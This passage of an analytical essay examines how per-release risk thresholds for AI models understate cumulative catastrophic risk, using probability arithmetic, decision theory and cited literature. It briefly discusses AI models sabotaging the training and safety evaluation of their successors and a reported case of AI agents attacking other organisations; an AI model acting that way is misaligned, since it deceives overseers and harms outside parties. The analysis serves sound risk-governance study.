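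One answer is to allow the shot if the chance that the skier is innocent falls below some threshold, say 5%. Suppose there are two skiers, about to cause two avalanches, and each has a 4% chance of being innocent. The rule allows shooting either one. But the chance that at least one is innocent is nearly 8%, so the rule seems to forbid shooting both. A developer whose threshold is 1% per release faces the same conflict if it would refuse an 18% risk for the series.

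Aboodi, Borer and Enoch (2008), in *Deontology, individualism, and uncertainty*, reply that the prohibition protects individual people. Each skier has a claim against being shot, and its strength depends on how likely that skier is to be innocent. Danger to someone else doesn't strengthen that claim. The two skiers don't combine into a third person who has an 8% chance of being innocent and a separate claim against being shot.

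This answer works well for the skiers but doesn't help AI developers much. The two shots endanger different people, whereas any model that could cause a global catastrophe endangers everyone, so the same people bear the risk from each release. If twenty models each expose a person to a 1% risk of death, that person faces a total risk of about 18% and can object to all of it. Concern for individuals is therefore a reason to add the risks up. The reply works better for harms that would fall on a different group each time.

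*Against the De Minimis Principle* (Lundgren and Stefánsson, 2020) argues that the more general idea that people may ignore any small enough risk fails whether they apply it locally or globally. Suppose a regulator assesses a chemical separately for each town and ignores any risk of a death below one in a thousand. If the risk is just under that limit in each of 5,000 towns, the regulator will approve a chemical that is almost certain to kill someone.

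The regulator can avoid this by assessing the whole population at once. But then it should also consider the population over time and the other chemicals it will approve later, and nobody can predict all of that. Ignoring small risks was appealing because it saved effort, and assessing them all together saves none. A developer has much the same choice between judging one release, which may hide a large total risk, and forecasting every release it will ever make.

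They have another objection, which applies even to a single decision. Suppose two kinds of playground paint are identical except that one carries a tiny risk of cancer. Someone who ignores the risk will think them equally good, although one is plainly better. Similarly, a company that ignores the risk from a model below its threshold has no reason to add even a free safeguard.

But ignoring a risk is different from accepting it. A patient may accept a high risk of side effects from a medicine that does enough good, and Lundgren and Stefánsson don't object to that. Their argument doesn't apply to a committee that weighs the risk of each release against its benefits, but it does apply to a procedure that exempts models below a threshold from that weighing.

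Aven and Seif (2022), in *On the foundation and use of the de minimis principle*, argued that the principle is useful for handling risk in practice. Its critics replied in *Can a knowledge threshold save the de minimis principle?* (2022). The philosopher Martin Smith defends the principle more radically, arguing that some risks don't add together. He incorporated this claim into decision theory in *Decision Theory and De Minimis Risk* (2022) and defended the underlying idea of risk in *Privileged worlds, additivity and maximal risk* (2026).

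On Smith's view, one legitimate measure of an event's risk is how much explanation it would need if it happened. Before a long drive, someone checks the fuel, the oil and the tyres. If the gauge shows a full tank and the car still runs out of fuel, there must be a special explanation, such as a broken gauge. The same is true of the oil and the tyres. If at least one of the three goes wrong, that also needs a special explanation, because whichever one went wrong needs one. So if every item on the list is low-risk in this sense, the whole trip is too, however long the list.

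A series of AI releases could pass this test if a catastrophe from any of the models would be bizarre, not merely improbable. Smith discusses a bomb that will explode if a particular set of numbers comes up in a lottery. That result would need no more explanation than any other, so he counts the risk as high however unlikely the explosion is. If testers found that a model's safeguards let through one harmful request in 10,000, apparently at random, that risk would resemble the lottery, and releasing even that one model would fail the test.

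Smith agrees that probabilities add up and that probability is a legitimate way to think about risk. *Can the Normic de minimis Expected Utility Theory save the de minimis Principle?* (Lundgren and Stefánsson, 2023) offers three arguments against his version of the principle. The simplest objection in this setting is that a developer should care how often catastrophes happen, regardless of how much explanation each one would require.

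A more modest reply to the critics seems better. A developer can keep its threshold as a shortcut if it sets the threshold with the whole series of releases in mind. To do that, it needs only a rough upper limit on the number of releases, not the complete forecast that Lundgren and Stefánsson rightly think impossible.

### Which way would a release committee err?

No published study appears to have tested a committee that approves AI models, so nobody knows whether such committees take too much risk or too little. Some features of the job should make members cautious. They may expect more blame for a disaster than credit for a successful launch, as Thaler's managers did. A catastrophe is also easy to picture, and if a report gives it a small probability, members may put too much weight on that probability.

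Other features push towards too much risk. The company sees the benefits of each release quickly, while the harm is unlikely and would fall mostly on outsiders. Harm falling on outsiders is an incentive problem that adding up the risks wouldn't fix. Every release that goes well also makes the next one feel safer. Finally, the members usually don't see a total, and seeing one helped most in the experiments.

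The written cut-off may matter more than any of this, because it determines which risks the committee discusses. A committee inclined to exaggerate small risks can't do so if the procedure ends once a model falls below the threshold. The same committee might therefore be too strict with the models it examines closely, where the danger is explicit and someone has to sign off on the release, and too lax about a long run of models that each fall just below the threshold. This is speculation, but if it's right, a committee's visible caution about its most dangerous model is poor evidence about the total risk it has accepted.

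## How much total risk can pass a threshold set for each release?

The total risk that can pass a per-release threshold depends on the number of releases and how their risks are related. Nobody knows the real probabilities of catastrophe, so those below are illustrative.

### Independent releases

If a release has probability p of causing a catastrophe, it has probability 1 − p of not causing one. If releases are independent, the probability that n of them all go well is 1 − p multiplied by itself n times. The cumulative risk is therefore

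1 − (1 − p)^n

| Number of releases | Total if each carries 1% | Total if each carries 0.1% | Total if each carries 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.6% | 1.0% | 0.1% |
| 20 | 18.2% | 2.0% | 0.2% |
| 50 | 39.5% | 4.9% | 0.5% |
| 100 | 63.4% | 9.5% | 1.0% |
| 200 | 86.6% | 18.1% | 2.0% |

When the total is small, it is close to n × p, so doubling the number of releases roughly doubles the risk. The benefits of the releases may add up too, so a large total doesn't prove that the series was a mistake.

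To keep the total risk over n releases at T, a developer must limit the risk of each release to 1 − (1 − T)^(1/n). A total of 1% over 50 releases requires a limit of about 0.02% each, which is fifty times stricter than a limit of 1% per release. Even a total of 10% requires about 0.2% each.

### Releases that share a fault

Models from one company are unlikely to fail independently, since they share training methods, safeguards and staff. Even software from separate teams tends to fail together. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) discusses experiments in which several teams wrote versions of the same program. Using several versions improved reliability much less than it would have if they had failed independently. The teams made similar mistakes, and some inputs were hard for every version.

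At the extreme, suppose there is a 1% chance that all 50 models share a hidden fault that would make any of them cause a catastrophe, and there is no other danger. Each release carries a 1% risk, but the total is also 1% because the first release already exposes the world to all of the risk.

A shared fault need not cause a catastrophe every time. Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini (2014), in *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*, give a formula for this case, which they developed for aircraft software. Let f be the probability that the software has no dangerous fault, and q the probability that faulty software fails on any one use. The probability of getting through n uses safely is

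f + (1 − f)(1 − q)^n

The second term shrinks as n grows, but the first doesn't. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a safeguard shared by every model has a serious flaw, and that with the flaw each release has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, so each release again carries a 1% risk. The total risk over 50 releases is 9.9%, and it cannot exceed 10% however many more follow.

This ceiling is more useful for aircraft than for AI. An airline may use the same software for decades, but an AI developer keeps changing its models, and each new model may have a fault that earlier ones lacked.

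Shared faults also raise the chance of repeated catastrophes. *R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems, points out that expected losses add up whether or not the risks are independent. If each of fifty releases has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe, the expected number of catastrophes is 0.5 either way. If the risks are independent, there is a 39.5% chance of at least one catastrophe, and probably only one. If all fifty releases share the fault, there is a 1% chance that they all go wrong. A developer should care mainly about the chance of at least one catastrophe if a single one would end everything, but otherwise the chance of many matters too.

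Shared faults can also raise p. Suppose one of a model's safeguards has a 10% chance of failing and another has a 20% chance. If they fail independently, both fail 2% of the time, but *R-BED* shows that if they share a weakness, both could fail up to 10% of the time. So if a developer gets a low total by assuming that its releases share faults, it can't also get a low p by assuming that its safeguards fail independently.

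### When nobody knows the rate

Risks can also be related because they all depend on the same unknown. For example, we may not know whether a company's methods make all its releases very safe or all of them dangerous. Statisticians often describe this kind of uncertainty with a beta distribution. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) explains that the distribution's two numbers work like a record of past cases. Beta(1, 99) is equivalent to having seen one catastrophe and 99 safe releases.

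The first new release then carries a risk of 1 in 100. If it goes well, the record grows by one safe release, so the next carries 1 in 101, then 1 in 102 and so on. The probability that all 50 are safe is

99/100 × 100/101 × … × 148/149 = 99/149

The chance of no catastrophe is 66.4%, so the total risk is 33.6%. This is lower than 39.5% because each safe release is evidence that the company's methods are good. After 50 safe releases, the estimated risk from the next one falls to 1 in 150, or 0.67%. The chance of at least one catastrophe in the following 50 is still 25%.

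The total risk depends heavily on how uncertain someone is about the rate to begin with. Beta(0.1, 9.9) also has an average of 1%, but is equivalent to a record only a tenth as long. It puts most of the probability on rates close to zero and a little on much higher ones, which gives a total risk of 16.8% over 50 releases.

In every row below, each release carries a 1% risk as assessed before the series begins.

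| How the risks are related | Total over 50 releases |
|---|---|
| No two releases would both cause a catastrophe | 50% |
| Independent, with a known rate | 39.5% |
| Same unknown rate, Beta(1, 99) | 33.6% |
| Same unknown rate, Beta(0.1, 9.9) | 16.8% |
| 10% chance of a flawed safeguard, which fails 10% of the time | 9.9% |
| One fault in every model or in none | 1% |

The total risk is between 1% and 50%, however the models' failures are related. That range is so wide that a per-release figure is nearly useless as a guide to the total. To narrow it, a committee would need to know how its models' failures are related, which it can't learn by reviewing one model.

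Releases may also share mistakes in how their risk is estimated. If a company uses the same method for every model and the method always puts the risk at a fifth of its true value, the errors won't cancel. The committee will think it has approved 50 releases at 0.1% each, for a total of 4.9%, when the real total is 22%.

### Risk that falls or rises

The risk may also change from one release to the next. If the first release carries a 1% risk and the risk halves each time, the total stays below 2%, because 1 + ½ + ¼ + … never exceeds 2. If the risk falls by a tenth each time, the total stays below 10%. A developer whose safeguards kept improving at either rate could keep releasing models without the total risk passing that limit.

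Risk could instead rise as models become more capable. Suppose it starts at 0.01% and doubles with each release. The tenth release carries a 5.1% risk, about half of the total for all ten, while the first five together carry only 0.3%. In this case, the developer would learn little from adding up past risks and should worry mainly about the next model.

A per-release threshold works well against a steep rise like this. A 1% limit would stop the eighth model, and the first seven would have a total risk of about 1.3%. But if the developer then added just enough safeguards to get the eighth model and each later one under the limit, each of those releases would carry a risk of nearly 1%, and the total would climb almost as fast as in the first column of the earlier table.

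It is unclear which pattern is closest to reality. Dangerous abilities are increasing; for example, OpenAI's Astra reached the Critical threshold. But the risk that matters is what remains after safeguards, and that could be rising or falling.

Earlier releases could also make later ones more dangerous. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Kasirzadeh (2024) argues that AI could bring about a catastrophe through many smaller harms, such as disinformation and cyberattacks, that gradually weaken society until an otherwise manageable shock causes it to collapse. A committee that looked only for a sudden catastrophe could miss this gradual damage and approve every release. If the first of fifty releases carried a 1% risk and each later one was 1.03 times as risky as the one before, the total risk would be 68%, compared with 39.5% if every release stayed at 1%.

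### What a safe record proves

A run of safe releases is weak evidence about small risks, but it does rule out large ones. After n safe releases, the highest rate that remains plausible at 95% confidence is

1 − 0.05^(1/n)

After 50 releases without a catastrophe, the 95% upper confidence limit on the risk per release is 5.8%. If each release carried that risk, a run of 50 without a catastrophe would still happen one time in twenty. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommend a simpler version to surgeons, who may have a perfect record only because they haven't done many operations. For more than about 30 cases, the limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of cases, which gives 6% for 50 releases.

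A developer would need 299 safe releases to show in this way that the rate is below 1%, and 2,995 to show that it is below 0.1%. At one release a month, that would take about 25 years and 250 years, respectively.

A clean record is also likely when the risk is small but still too large. *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026) describes an experiment in which AI models' tools were supposed to fail at random, but very rarely. The 90 sets of trials at the three lowest failure rates produced no failures. With 50 trials at a rate of 0.1%, there is a 95% chance of seeing none, so the lack of failures came from the small number of trials and gave no evidence about how the models behave when a tool fails.

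The same problem makes it hard to tell an acceptable risk per release from an unacceptable one. The chance that 50 releases are all safe is 99% if each carries a 0.02% risk of catastrophe, and 60.5% if each carries a 1% risk. Someone who initially thought these two rates equally likely should be only 62% confident in the lower one after seeing 50 safe releases.

The 5.8% is the highest risk per release that the record doesn't rule out, not an estimate of the actual risk. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that combining several such limits gives an even more pessimistic result. Putting 5.8% into the formula for the next 50 releases would give a 95% chance of catastrophe, which is an absurd conclusion to draw from a record with no catastrophes.

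In an example from Winkler and colleagues, doctors have used a new contrast agent, a substance that makes scans clearer, on 167 patients without a serious reaction. The 3/n rule gives an upper limit of 1.8%. But the old agent caused such reactions in only 0.15% of patients. If doctors start by expecting the new one to be similar, their estimate after the 167 cases might be about 0.02%. Most of their confidence comes from experience with the old agent.

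AI developers have no comparable record for models with new abilities. Littlewood and Strigini say that experience with older products can justify confidence in a new one only if it is very similar to them, and that nobody has a convincing way to measure similarity between software products. If a developer's first 40 models were too weak to cause a catastrophe, their safety is poor evidence that the next ten will be safe.

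### What n counts

So far n has counted releases, but a developer could also count updates, months of use or something else. The same risk can look very different depending on the unit. For example, aviation's limit for just one of an aircraft's many critical systems is one catastrophic failure per billion flight-hours. That risk looks tiny per hour, but Littlewood and Strigini note that it amounts to about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years.

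Counting risk per release makes most sense if the danger comes mainly from introducing a new ability, but counting it per month is better if the danger comes from use. A model that carries a 0.1% risk per month carries 2.4% over two years, and ten such models together carry 21%. When a company publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, other people can keep using the model after the company has moved on to others, so the risk keeps accumulating.

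If a developer replaces one large release with four smaller updates and applies the same 1% limit to each, it allows about four times as much total risk. Smaller changes may well carry less risk, but the rule doesn't require them to.

The total also depends on the number of developers. If five companies each make ten independent releases, each with a 1% risk of catastrophe, each company's total is 9.6%, but their combined total is 39.5%. Even if every company kept its own total to 1%, the combined total would be 4.9%. The combined total is what matters to people outside these companies, who have no reason to care which company causes a catastrophe.

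Mehta (2026), in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, argues that AI developers' safety policies have the same gap as bank regulation before the 2008 financial crisis. Regulators checked individual banks but paid too little attention to risks building up across all of them, and the safety policies likewise deal with single models or single release decisions. Risks can also be related across companies, because someone who finds a way around one company's safeguards may be able to use it on similar systems elsewhere before any company's review accounts for it.

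Adding up the risks from several developers' models could overstate the total if the models offer the same dangerous help, because an attacker needs only one of them. But if each company subtracts the risk that its competitors' models already pose, all of them may report almost no added risk, leaving their shared risk uncounted. Koessler and colleagues raise a related concern that if companies also account for models they expect competitors to release, each might behave recklessly partly because it expects the others to.

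### When nobody can estimate p

This arithmetic seems to require distinguishing a 1% risk from a 0.02% risk, and estimates of AI risk are far too unreliable for that. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, add that numbers can give a false sense of precision, and that it is unclear how to combine harms as different as cyberattacks, biological weapons and discrimination. They found that developers tend to accept risks one at a time in their safety frameworks, which often give no method for combining them, even for a single model.

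Some developers' limits aren't numbers, so they can't be put into a formula. For example, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) criticises one company for promising to reduce risk to "moderate levels" without defining "moderate".

Testing before release is of limited help. A test can include far more prompts than a company will ever have releases, but *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) shows that a clean result reveals little about rare harms. Suppose a model gives no harmful answers to 520 test prompts. That result is about 14 times as likely if the model's true rate of harmful answers is 0.5% as it is if the rate is 1%, so it is good evidence for the lower rate. But it is only 1.3 times as likely at 0.05% as at 0.1%, so it barely distinguishes those two rates. These are rates of harmful answers, which are much easier to observe than catastrophes.

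Skilled testers can provide better evidence of safety than a long list of prompts. If a team would break an unsafe model 90% of the time and a safe one only 10% of the time, a single failed attempt multiplies the odds that the model is safe by nine. A committee can use this result to help sort safer models from more dangerous ones, but can't tell from it how likely a catastrophe is.

Collman, Rogero and Brewer, in *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, want developers to give numbers anyway. They reviewed five companies' frameworks, the latest from March 2025, and found that none specified how much remaining risk was acceptable or provided for estimating probabilities. They argue that good engineering requires a number, even a guess, so that others can criticise it and the company can revise it. Companies may guess low, but others can challenge a low guess more easily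 if it is stated.

A rough range would reflect the uncertainty better than a single number, and it can still be informative. If p could be anywhere from 0.01% to 1%, the total risk over 50 independent releases could be anywhere from 0.5% to 39.5%. If the two ends are treated as equally likely and everything between them is ignored, the expected total risk is 20%. Nearly all of that comes from the high end, so being uncertain about p is not a reason for reassurance.

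The objection also applies to the per-release threshold. A committee that says a release is under a 1% limit has already made a judgement about p. If it can't estimate p well enough to calculate the total risk, it may not know whether the release is under the limit either. Capability thresholds don't require that judgement, but they leave the total unknown.

Part of the argument needs no estimate of p. Another release can't reduce the chance that at least one release in the series causes a catastrophe. A limit on each release keeps the total risk low only if the developer releases few models relative to how strict the limit is, the risk falls quickly from one release to the next, or most of the danger comes from faults that the models share. A developer can at least say which of these it is relying on. The number of releases is the easiest to check, because the developer chooses it.

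## When can releases be judged separately without losing anything?

Twenty releases can be worth a combined 18% risk of catastrophe if each is worth its own 1% and none affects the others.

### The case for judging each release alone

Suppose a release brings a benefit b and has a probability p of causing a catastrophe with harm L. On average it is worth b − p × L, so someone who cares only about averages should approve it whenever b is greater than p × L. If b is 1, L is 50 and p is 1%, the average harm is 0.5 and the average net benefit is 0.5.

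Average gains add up, so twenty such releases gain 10 on average, more than any smaller selection of them. A developer that capped its total risk at 5% would have to stop after five releases and gain only 2.5.

This holds even if the models share faults, because the expected total loss is still the sum of each model's expected loss. So the committee doesn't need to know how its models' failures are related, or how many releases will follow. It can also ignore risks that are over. If the first nineteen models caused no harm and are no longer in use, the risks they once posed are not a reason to refuse the twentieth.

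But the argument supports only a committee that weighs benefits against risks, not a threshold on p alone. With L at 50, a 1% limit would let through a release with a benefit of 0.1 and a 0.9% risk, which loses 0.35 on average. It would also stop a release with a benefit of 2 and a 1.5% risk, which gains 1.25 on average. Both decisions are wrong whether the releases are judged one at a time or as a series.

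### Caution about large losses

People who care about more than the average outcome can also judge risks separately without losing anything. Rabin and Weizsäcker made an exception to their theorem for people whose caution about a gamble doesn't change with their wealth. Such a person scores a total of w as −e^(−rw), where r measures how cautious they are. If two releases have independent outcomes x and y, the average of e^(−r(x + y)) is the average of e^(−rx) multiplied by the average of e^(−ry). The person wants this product to be as small as possible, so they can minimise each factor separately. The multiplication works only if the outcomes are independent, so a cautious developer whose models share a fault can't use this argument to justify judging each release alone.

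In Zhang's theory, narrow bracketing also agrees with the standard theory of rational choice when the overall value is the sum of a separate term for each source of risk.

Most economists assume that people become less cautious about a gamble of a given size as they get richer. Whelan (2024), in *Samuelson's Fallacy of Large Numbers With Decreasing Absolute Risk Aversion*, shows that such a person can be right to accept one favourable gamble but refuse several. In one example, someone needs wealth of at least $401 to accept a single coin toss that wins $200 or loses $100, but $1,103 to accept eleven. In another, a slightly less cautious person with $1,719 would accept twelve tosses that each win $110 or lose $100 rather than none, but would prefer six. These gamblers commit to every toss at once, so the result applies better to models in use at the same time than to models the company has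 retired.

Caution matters less when the stakes are small. Samuelson noted that anyone who follows the standard theory will accept a favourable bet if it is small enough, because a small change in wealth barely changes the value they place on another dollar. This reasoning may not apply to a catastrophe, which could make a whole society much poorer.

In *Averting Catastrophes*, Martin and Pindyck (2015) consider a future catastrophe that will halve people's consumption unless they prevent it. If it is the only threat, preventing it is worth giving up as much as 33% of consumption, now and later. If a second catastrophe of the same size is also coming, preventing the first is worth 40%, because a further loss hurts people more when they are already poor. A committee that ignored other dangers would therefore undervalue preventing this one.

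The same example shows how judging threats singly can make people too cautious. Suppose preventing each catastrophe costs 35% of consumption. The best choice is then to prevent only one. Each seems worth preventing on its own because 35% is less than 40%, but giving up the first 35% makes the next sacrifice more painful. Tackling the worst threat first and then considering the others can also fail. In an example with three catastrophes, Martin and Pindyck find it best to prevent the second and third and accept the first, even though the first would be the right choice if society could prevent only one.

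These sacrifices are far larger than the cost of safeguards on one AI model. Martin and Pindyck agree that the usual cost-benefit analysis works for projects that are small and few, but fails when projects are large, or small but numerous enough to matter together. A long series of AI releases could well be such a case.

### A catastrophe that ends the series

The strongest objection to the b > p × L rule is that it assumes the company can carry on after a catastrophe. If a catastrophe ends the series, it also destroys the benefits of every later release.

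Let V be the value of continuing, meaning what the later releases are worth after subtracting their own risks. If the company skips this release, it keeps V. If it goes ahead, it gains b, has a probability p of losing L, and keeps V only if no catastrophe happens. Going ahead is at least as good if

b − p × L + (1 − p) × V ≥ V

which simplifies to

b ≥ p × (L + V)

If b is 1 and L is 50, the highest acceptable risk is 2% without V and 1.25% when V is 30. Judged alone, a release with a 1.5% risk has an expected gain of 0.25. But the same risk applies to V, which adds an expected loss of 0.45, so the company should skip the release.

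If each later release had a benefit of 1 and a 0.5% risk, about 45 of them would give a V of 30. V shrinks as fewer releases remain, so the company should be most careful at the start and gradually raise the limit to 2% for the last release.

Adding V counts later benefits twice if L already includes everything society would lose. OpenAI's definition of severe harm covers deaths, injuries and economic losses, so a committee using it would probably leave V out of L. But not every catastrophe would end the series. A cyberattack that did hundreds of billions of dollars of damage might lead to a ban on new models, or only to stricter rules. If half of all catastrophes would end the series, the limit in the example is 1.54%.

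V also depends on how much people care about the future. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) points out that if people discount the future, the early gains from faster growth can outweigh the loss from extinction, even if extinction is certain eventually.

In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) applies similar reasoning to how long humanity should use an AI that speeds up economic growth but might cause extinction. In the main example, each year of use raises consumption by 10% and carries a 1% risk of extinction. Jones estimates that Americans value a year of life at about six times a year's consumption, so a 1% risk of extinction is as bad as losing 6% of consumption. The growth is worth more than that, so people should use the AI.

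As people get richer, they value a year of life at a higher multiple of their consumption. When that multiple reaches ten, the loss from the 1% risk equals the gain from the 10% growth, and they should stop. How soon that happens depends on how much people benefit from extra wealth. If every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to their well-being, they should continue for 40 years, until consumption is 55 times higher, and accept a one-in-three chance of extinction. If well-being has a ceiling, as in other standard versions of the theory, they should stop much sooner. In one such version, they should stop after four and a half years, at a total risk of 4%.

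If the risk is 2% a year instead of 1%, people shouldn't use the AI at all in any of these versions. Jones calls both figures made up, so the results can't be used to decide what risk is acceptable. But they show that even a one-in-three chance of extinction can come from a series of choices that are each correct by the chooser's own standards. They also show how good outcomes can prevent releases from being judged separately. The AI is equally dangerous in year 1 and year 41, but people should accept the risk in year 1 and not in year 41, because by then they have more to lose.

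Jones found one important exception in the versions with a ceiling, which otherwise imply that people should accept little risk. If AI also makes people live longer, they may reasonably accept much larger risks, because they would be risking their lives for extra years, whose value doesn't fall as quickly as the value of extra wealth.

### A limit for each release, set from the whole series

A committee may be able to judge releases one at a time even when they affect one another. In the earlier example, it could apply the 1.25% limit to a release with a benefit of 1 without thinking about the future, because the limit already includes V.

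A cap on total risk can work the same way. Suppose a company wants to keep the total risk from four possible releases to 0.5%.

| Model | Benefit | Risk | Benefit for each 0.1 points of risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0.2% | 5 |
| B | 6 | 0.3% | 2 |
| C | 4 | 0.4% | 1 |
| D | 0.2 | 0.2% | 0.1 |

The best choice is A and B, which together use up the 0.5% and bring a benefit of 16. The company can reach it by holding every release to the same standard, say a benefit of at least 1.5 for each 0.1 percentage points of risk. A needs a benefit of 3 and brings 10, and B needs 4.5 and brings 6, so both go ahead. C needs 6 but brings 4, and D needs 3 but brings 0.2, so neither does. Whoever reviews B needs to know the standard but nothing about A, C or D.

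A limit of 0.25% on each release would also keep the total risk under 0.5%, but it would approve A and D, for a benefit of only 10.2. A shared price is better than an equal limit because it reserves the available risk for the releases that offer the most benefit per unit of risk.

Whoever sets the price still needs a forecast of future releases. The committee will approve too many releases and break the cap if the price is too low, and the company will give up good releases unnecessarily if it's too high. Engineers planning Mars landings have faced the same problem. According to Tech Briefs, planners often discourage risky manoeuvres by putting an arbitrary penalty on failure, but this can't guarantee that the chance of losing the mission stays below a given limit. A newer method starts with a limit for the whole mission and divides it among the stages.

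The cap also needs a justification. Someone who cares only about average benefits and harms, and who has put the right values on L and V, has no reason to want one. A cap makes more sense for people who don't trust the values put on L and V, or who think developers have no right to impose more than a certain amount of risk on everyone else.

### Replacing old models

Suppose an old model carries a 0.1% risk of catastrophe for each month of use, and a new one carries 0.08%. If the company replaces the old model with the new one, the monthly risk falls. A committee with a limit of 0.05% a month would block the new model and leave the more dangerous one in use. If the company keeps both, and people use each as much as they would have used it alone, the monthly risk rises to about 0.18%. So the committee can't judge the release without knowing what will happen to the old model.

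Benefits can overlap too. Suppose two similar models would each bring a benefit of 1 alone but only 1.2 together, because they do much of the same work. If each causes an expected harm of 0.5, releasing one gives a net benefit of 0.5, while releasing both gives only 0.2. A committee that credits each model with its full benefit will approve both, even though releasing only one would be better and carry half the risk.

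The committee can fix this by comparing the world with the new model to the world as it already is. The second model's benefit is then counted as 0.2, and the model fails. This accounts for earlier releases, whose effects the committee can at least try to observe, but not for later ones, because the next model may make the one under review redundant before it has done enough good to justify its risk.

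Replacement works only if the company can withdraw the old model. It can shut down a model that runs on its own computers, but once it has published a model's weights, it can't make people delete their copies. A committee could in principle still judge such a release alone by counting all the harm the model will ever do, but that harm depends on what comes later. People may combine the old model with better tools or retrain it by methods nobody has invented yet.

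### Models that change the risk from later models

A model could also make its successors more dangerous. Anthropic's plan for managing catastrophic risks, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), considers AI systems that AI companies use heavily in their own work. Such a system might have the opportunity to manipulate how the company trains and deploys later models, and the evidence the company uses to judge their safety. Anthropic is concerned about sabotage, deliberate or not, that would make a later global catastrophe much more likely.

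A review of one release could easily miss the risk that a model adds to later releases. Suppose a model can't cause a catastrophe itself, but its influence adds 0.1 percentage points to the risk from each of the next twenty models. If a catastrophe is a loss of 50, the expected loss from that influence is 1, which cancels the whole benefit of a model with b = 1. The committee reviewing the model would find no direct risk. If the model also distorted the later safety tests, the committee would miss the extra risk in those reviews too.

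A company can use a model internally for months before offering it to the public. The influence may begin during that time, in which case even a perfect release decision comes too late to prevent it.

Models can also make later ones more dangerous by gradually weakening society, as Kasirzadeh fears.

A release might also make later ones safer. A model that can find security holes can help defenders repair them, leaving fewer for attackers who get hold of a similar model later. Suppose such a model carries a 0.3% risk but reduces the risk from each of the next ten by 0.05 percentage points. Releasing it lowers the total risk by about 0.2 points, but a committee that judges each model alone against a 0.25% limit would refuse. Martin and Pindyck make a similar point about catastrophes in general, noting that work to prevent nuclear terrorism might also help prevent bioterrorism.

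Whether a model helps defenders more than attackers depends partly on timing. Defenders have to find a security flaw, write a patch and get people to install it, while an attacker needs only one flaw that somebody hasn't patched. A company can help defenders by giving them access first. Defense may be harder in biology, where a model could help someone design a pathogen well before anyone can make and distribute a vaccine.

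### Learning from deployment

Releasing a model also teaches the company and the public how models fail, which can make later ones safer. A committee that counted only a release's direct benefits and harms would miss the value of this information and might be too strict.

*How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans, 2024) shows this with a two-period model. Suppose a technology brings a benefit of 1 in each period but has a 26% chance of being harmful, in which case it also does damage of 4 in each period. The expected value of using it in the first period is 1 − 0.26 × 4 = −0.04, so someone who considered only that period would not use it.

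But full use in the first period reveals whether the technology is harmful. If it is, society can withdraw it, and if it isn't, society gains another 1. That adds 0.74 on average, for a total gain of 0.70 (ignoring people's preference for earlier benefits).

If society can't withdraw the technology, full use loses 0.04 in both periods. A partial launch can still be worthwhile, even though it can't be reversed either. Gans assumes that the chance of discovering a harm is proportional to how widely people use the technology. On that assumption, starting with half of full use and expanding only if no harm appears gains about 0.14 on average.

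Gans was mainly thinking of job losses, misinformation and threats to cybersecurity. The argument is much weaker for catastrophes, because we might discover that a model can cause one only when it does. Learning from deployment helps most when smaller failures give warning of larger ones, but even smaller failures can harm others. According to TechSpot, OpenAI announced that it was slowing development, and treated monitoring and containing its systems as more urgent, partly because its own agents had attacked other organisations, including Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

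Companies can also learn by waiting, for example while researchers test a model in the laboratory. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman assume that society learns about risks over time. They find that society should adopt a new technology gradually, usually slowly at first and faster later. Gans reaches a different conclusion, mainly because he assumes the information comes from a different source.

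In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) allow for both kinds of learning and assume that nobody can scale a technology back once it has grown. Holding back then has extra value because it keeps open the choice to stop if bad news arrives. A company that judged today's expansion only by today's expected benefits and harms would ignore that value and might expand too quickly.

Their solution is a speed limit, which caps how far a company may scale up the technology in each period and changes as information arrives. The regulator sets the limit by working out the path it would choose if it controlled the technology itself. They prove that this gives the best guaranteed result for a regulator that doesn't know what the company has learned, or how much more the company stands to gain than the public. Under somewhat narrower conditions, it is also the only such policy that the regulator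 would never later want to abandon. Here too, a limit on each step can work if the regulator derives it from the whole path.

AI developers learn about catastrophic risks from both laboratory tests and public use, and it is unclear which is more informative. Tests are safer but may miss what millions of users would find. If most of the useful evidence comes from tests, developers have little reason to accept extra risk to learn more. If it comes from use, a small release of a weaker model could be worth more than its direct benefits suggest.

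### Which releases are separable?

| Release | Can a committee judge it alone? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| A speech-transcription model with no dangerous abilities | Yes | It has almost no effect on catastrophic risk or on other models |
| A minor update that replaces the previous version | Yes, if its benefits must justify any extra risk | The company withdraws the old version, so only the difference matters |
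| A model with dangerous abilities and public weights | No | Nobody can withdraw it, and later tools may make it more dangerous |
| A model that helps to train or test its successors | No | It can affect both the risk from later models and the evidence about that risk |
| A model that could cause a catastrophe that ends the series | Only if the limit includes V | A catastrophe would also destroy the benefits of later models |
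| A more capable model on the company's own computers, with the old one still available | Disputed | It depends on how much people's use of the two overlaps, and what the company learns |
| A model that finds security holes, offered to defenders first | Disputed | It depends on whether defenders can repair the holes before attackers find them |

A real release can belong in several rows. A company might offer its newest model on its own computers, keep the old one available for a while, and use the new one to write code for the next. That internal use alone means the release can't be judged separately from later ones, even if everything else about it is harmless. As AI does more of the building of AI, fewer frontier releases will be separable.

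Judging each model alone doesn't necessarily lead developers to release too much. A committee that does so will be too strict if a model's main effect on the future is to strengthen defences or reveal a fault while it is still easy to fix. It will be too lax if the main effect is to weaken oversight of the model's successors. Even with an accurate estimate of the model's own risk, the committee might not know which mistake it was making.

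## Do AI developers' release rules and the law count risk from earlier releases?

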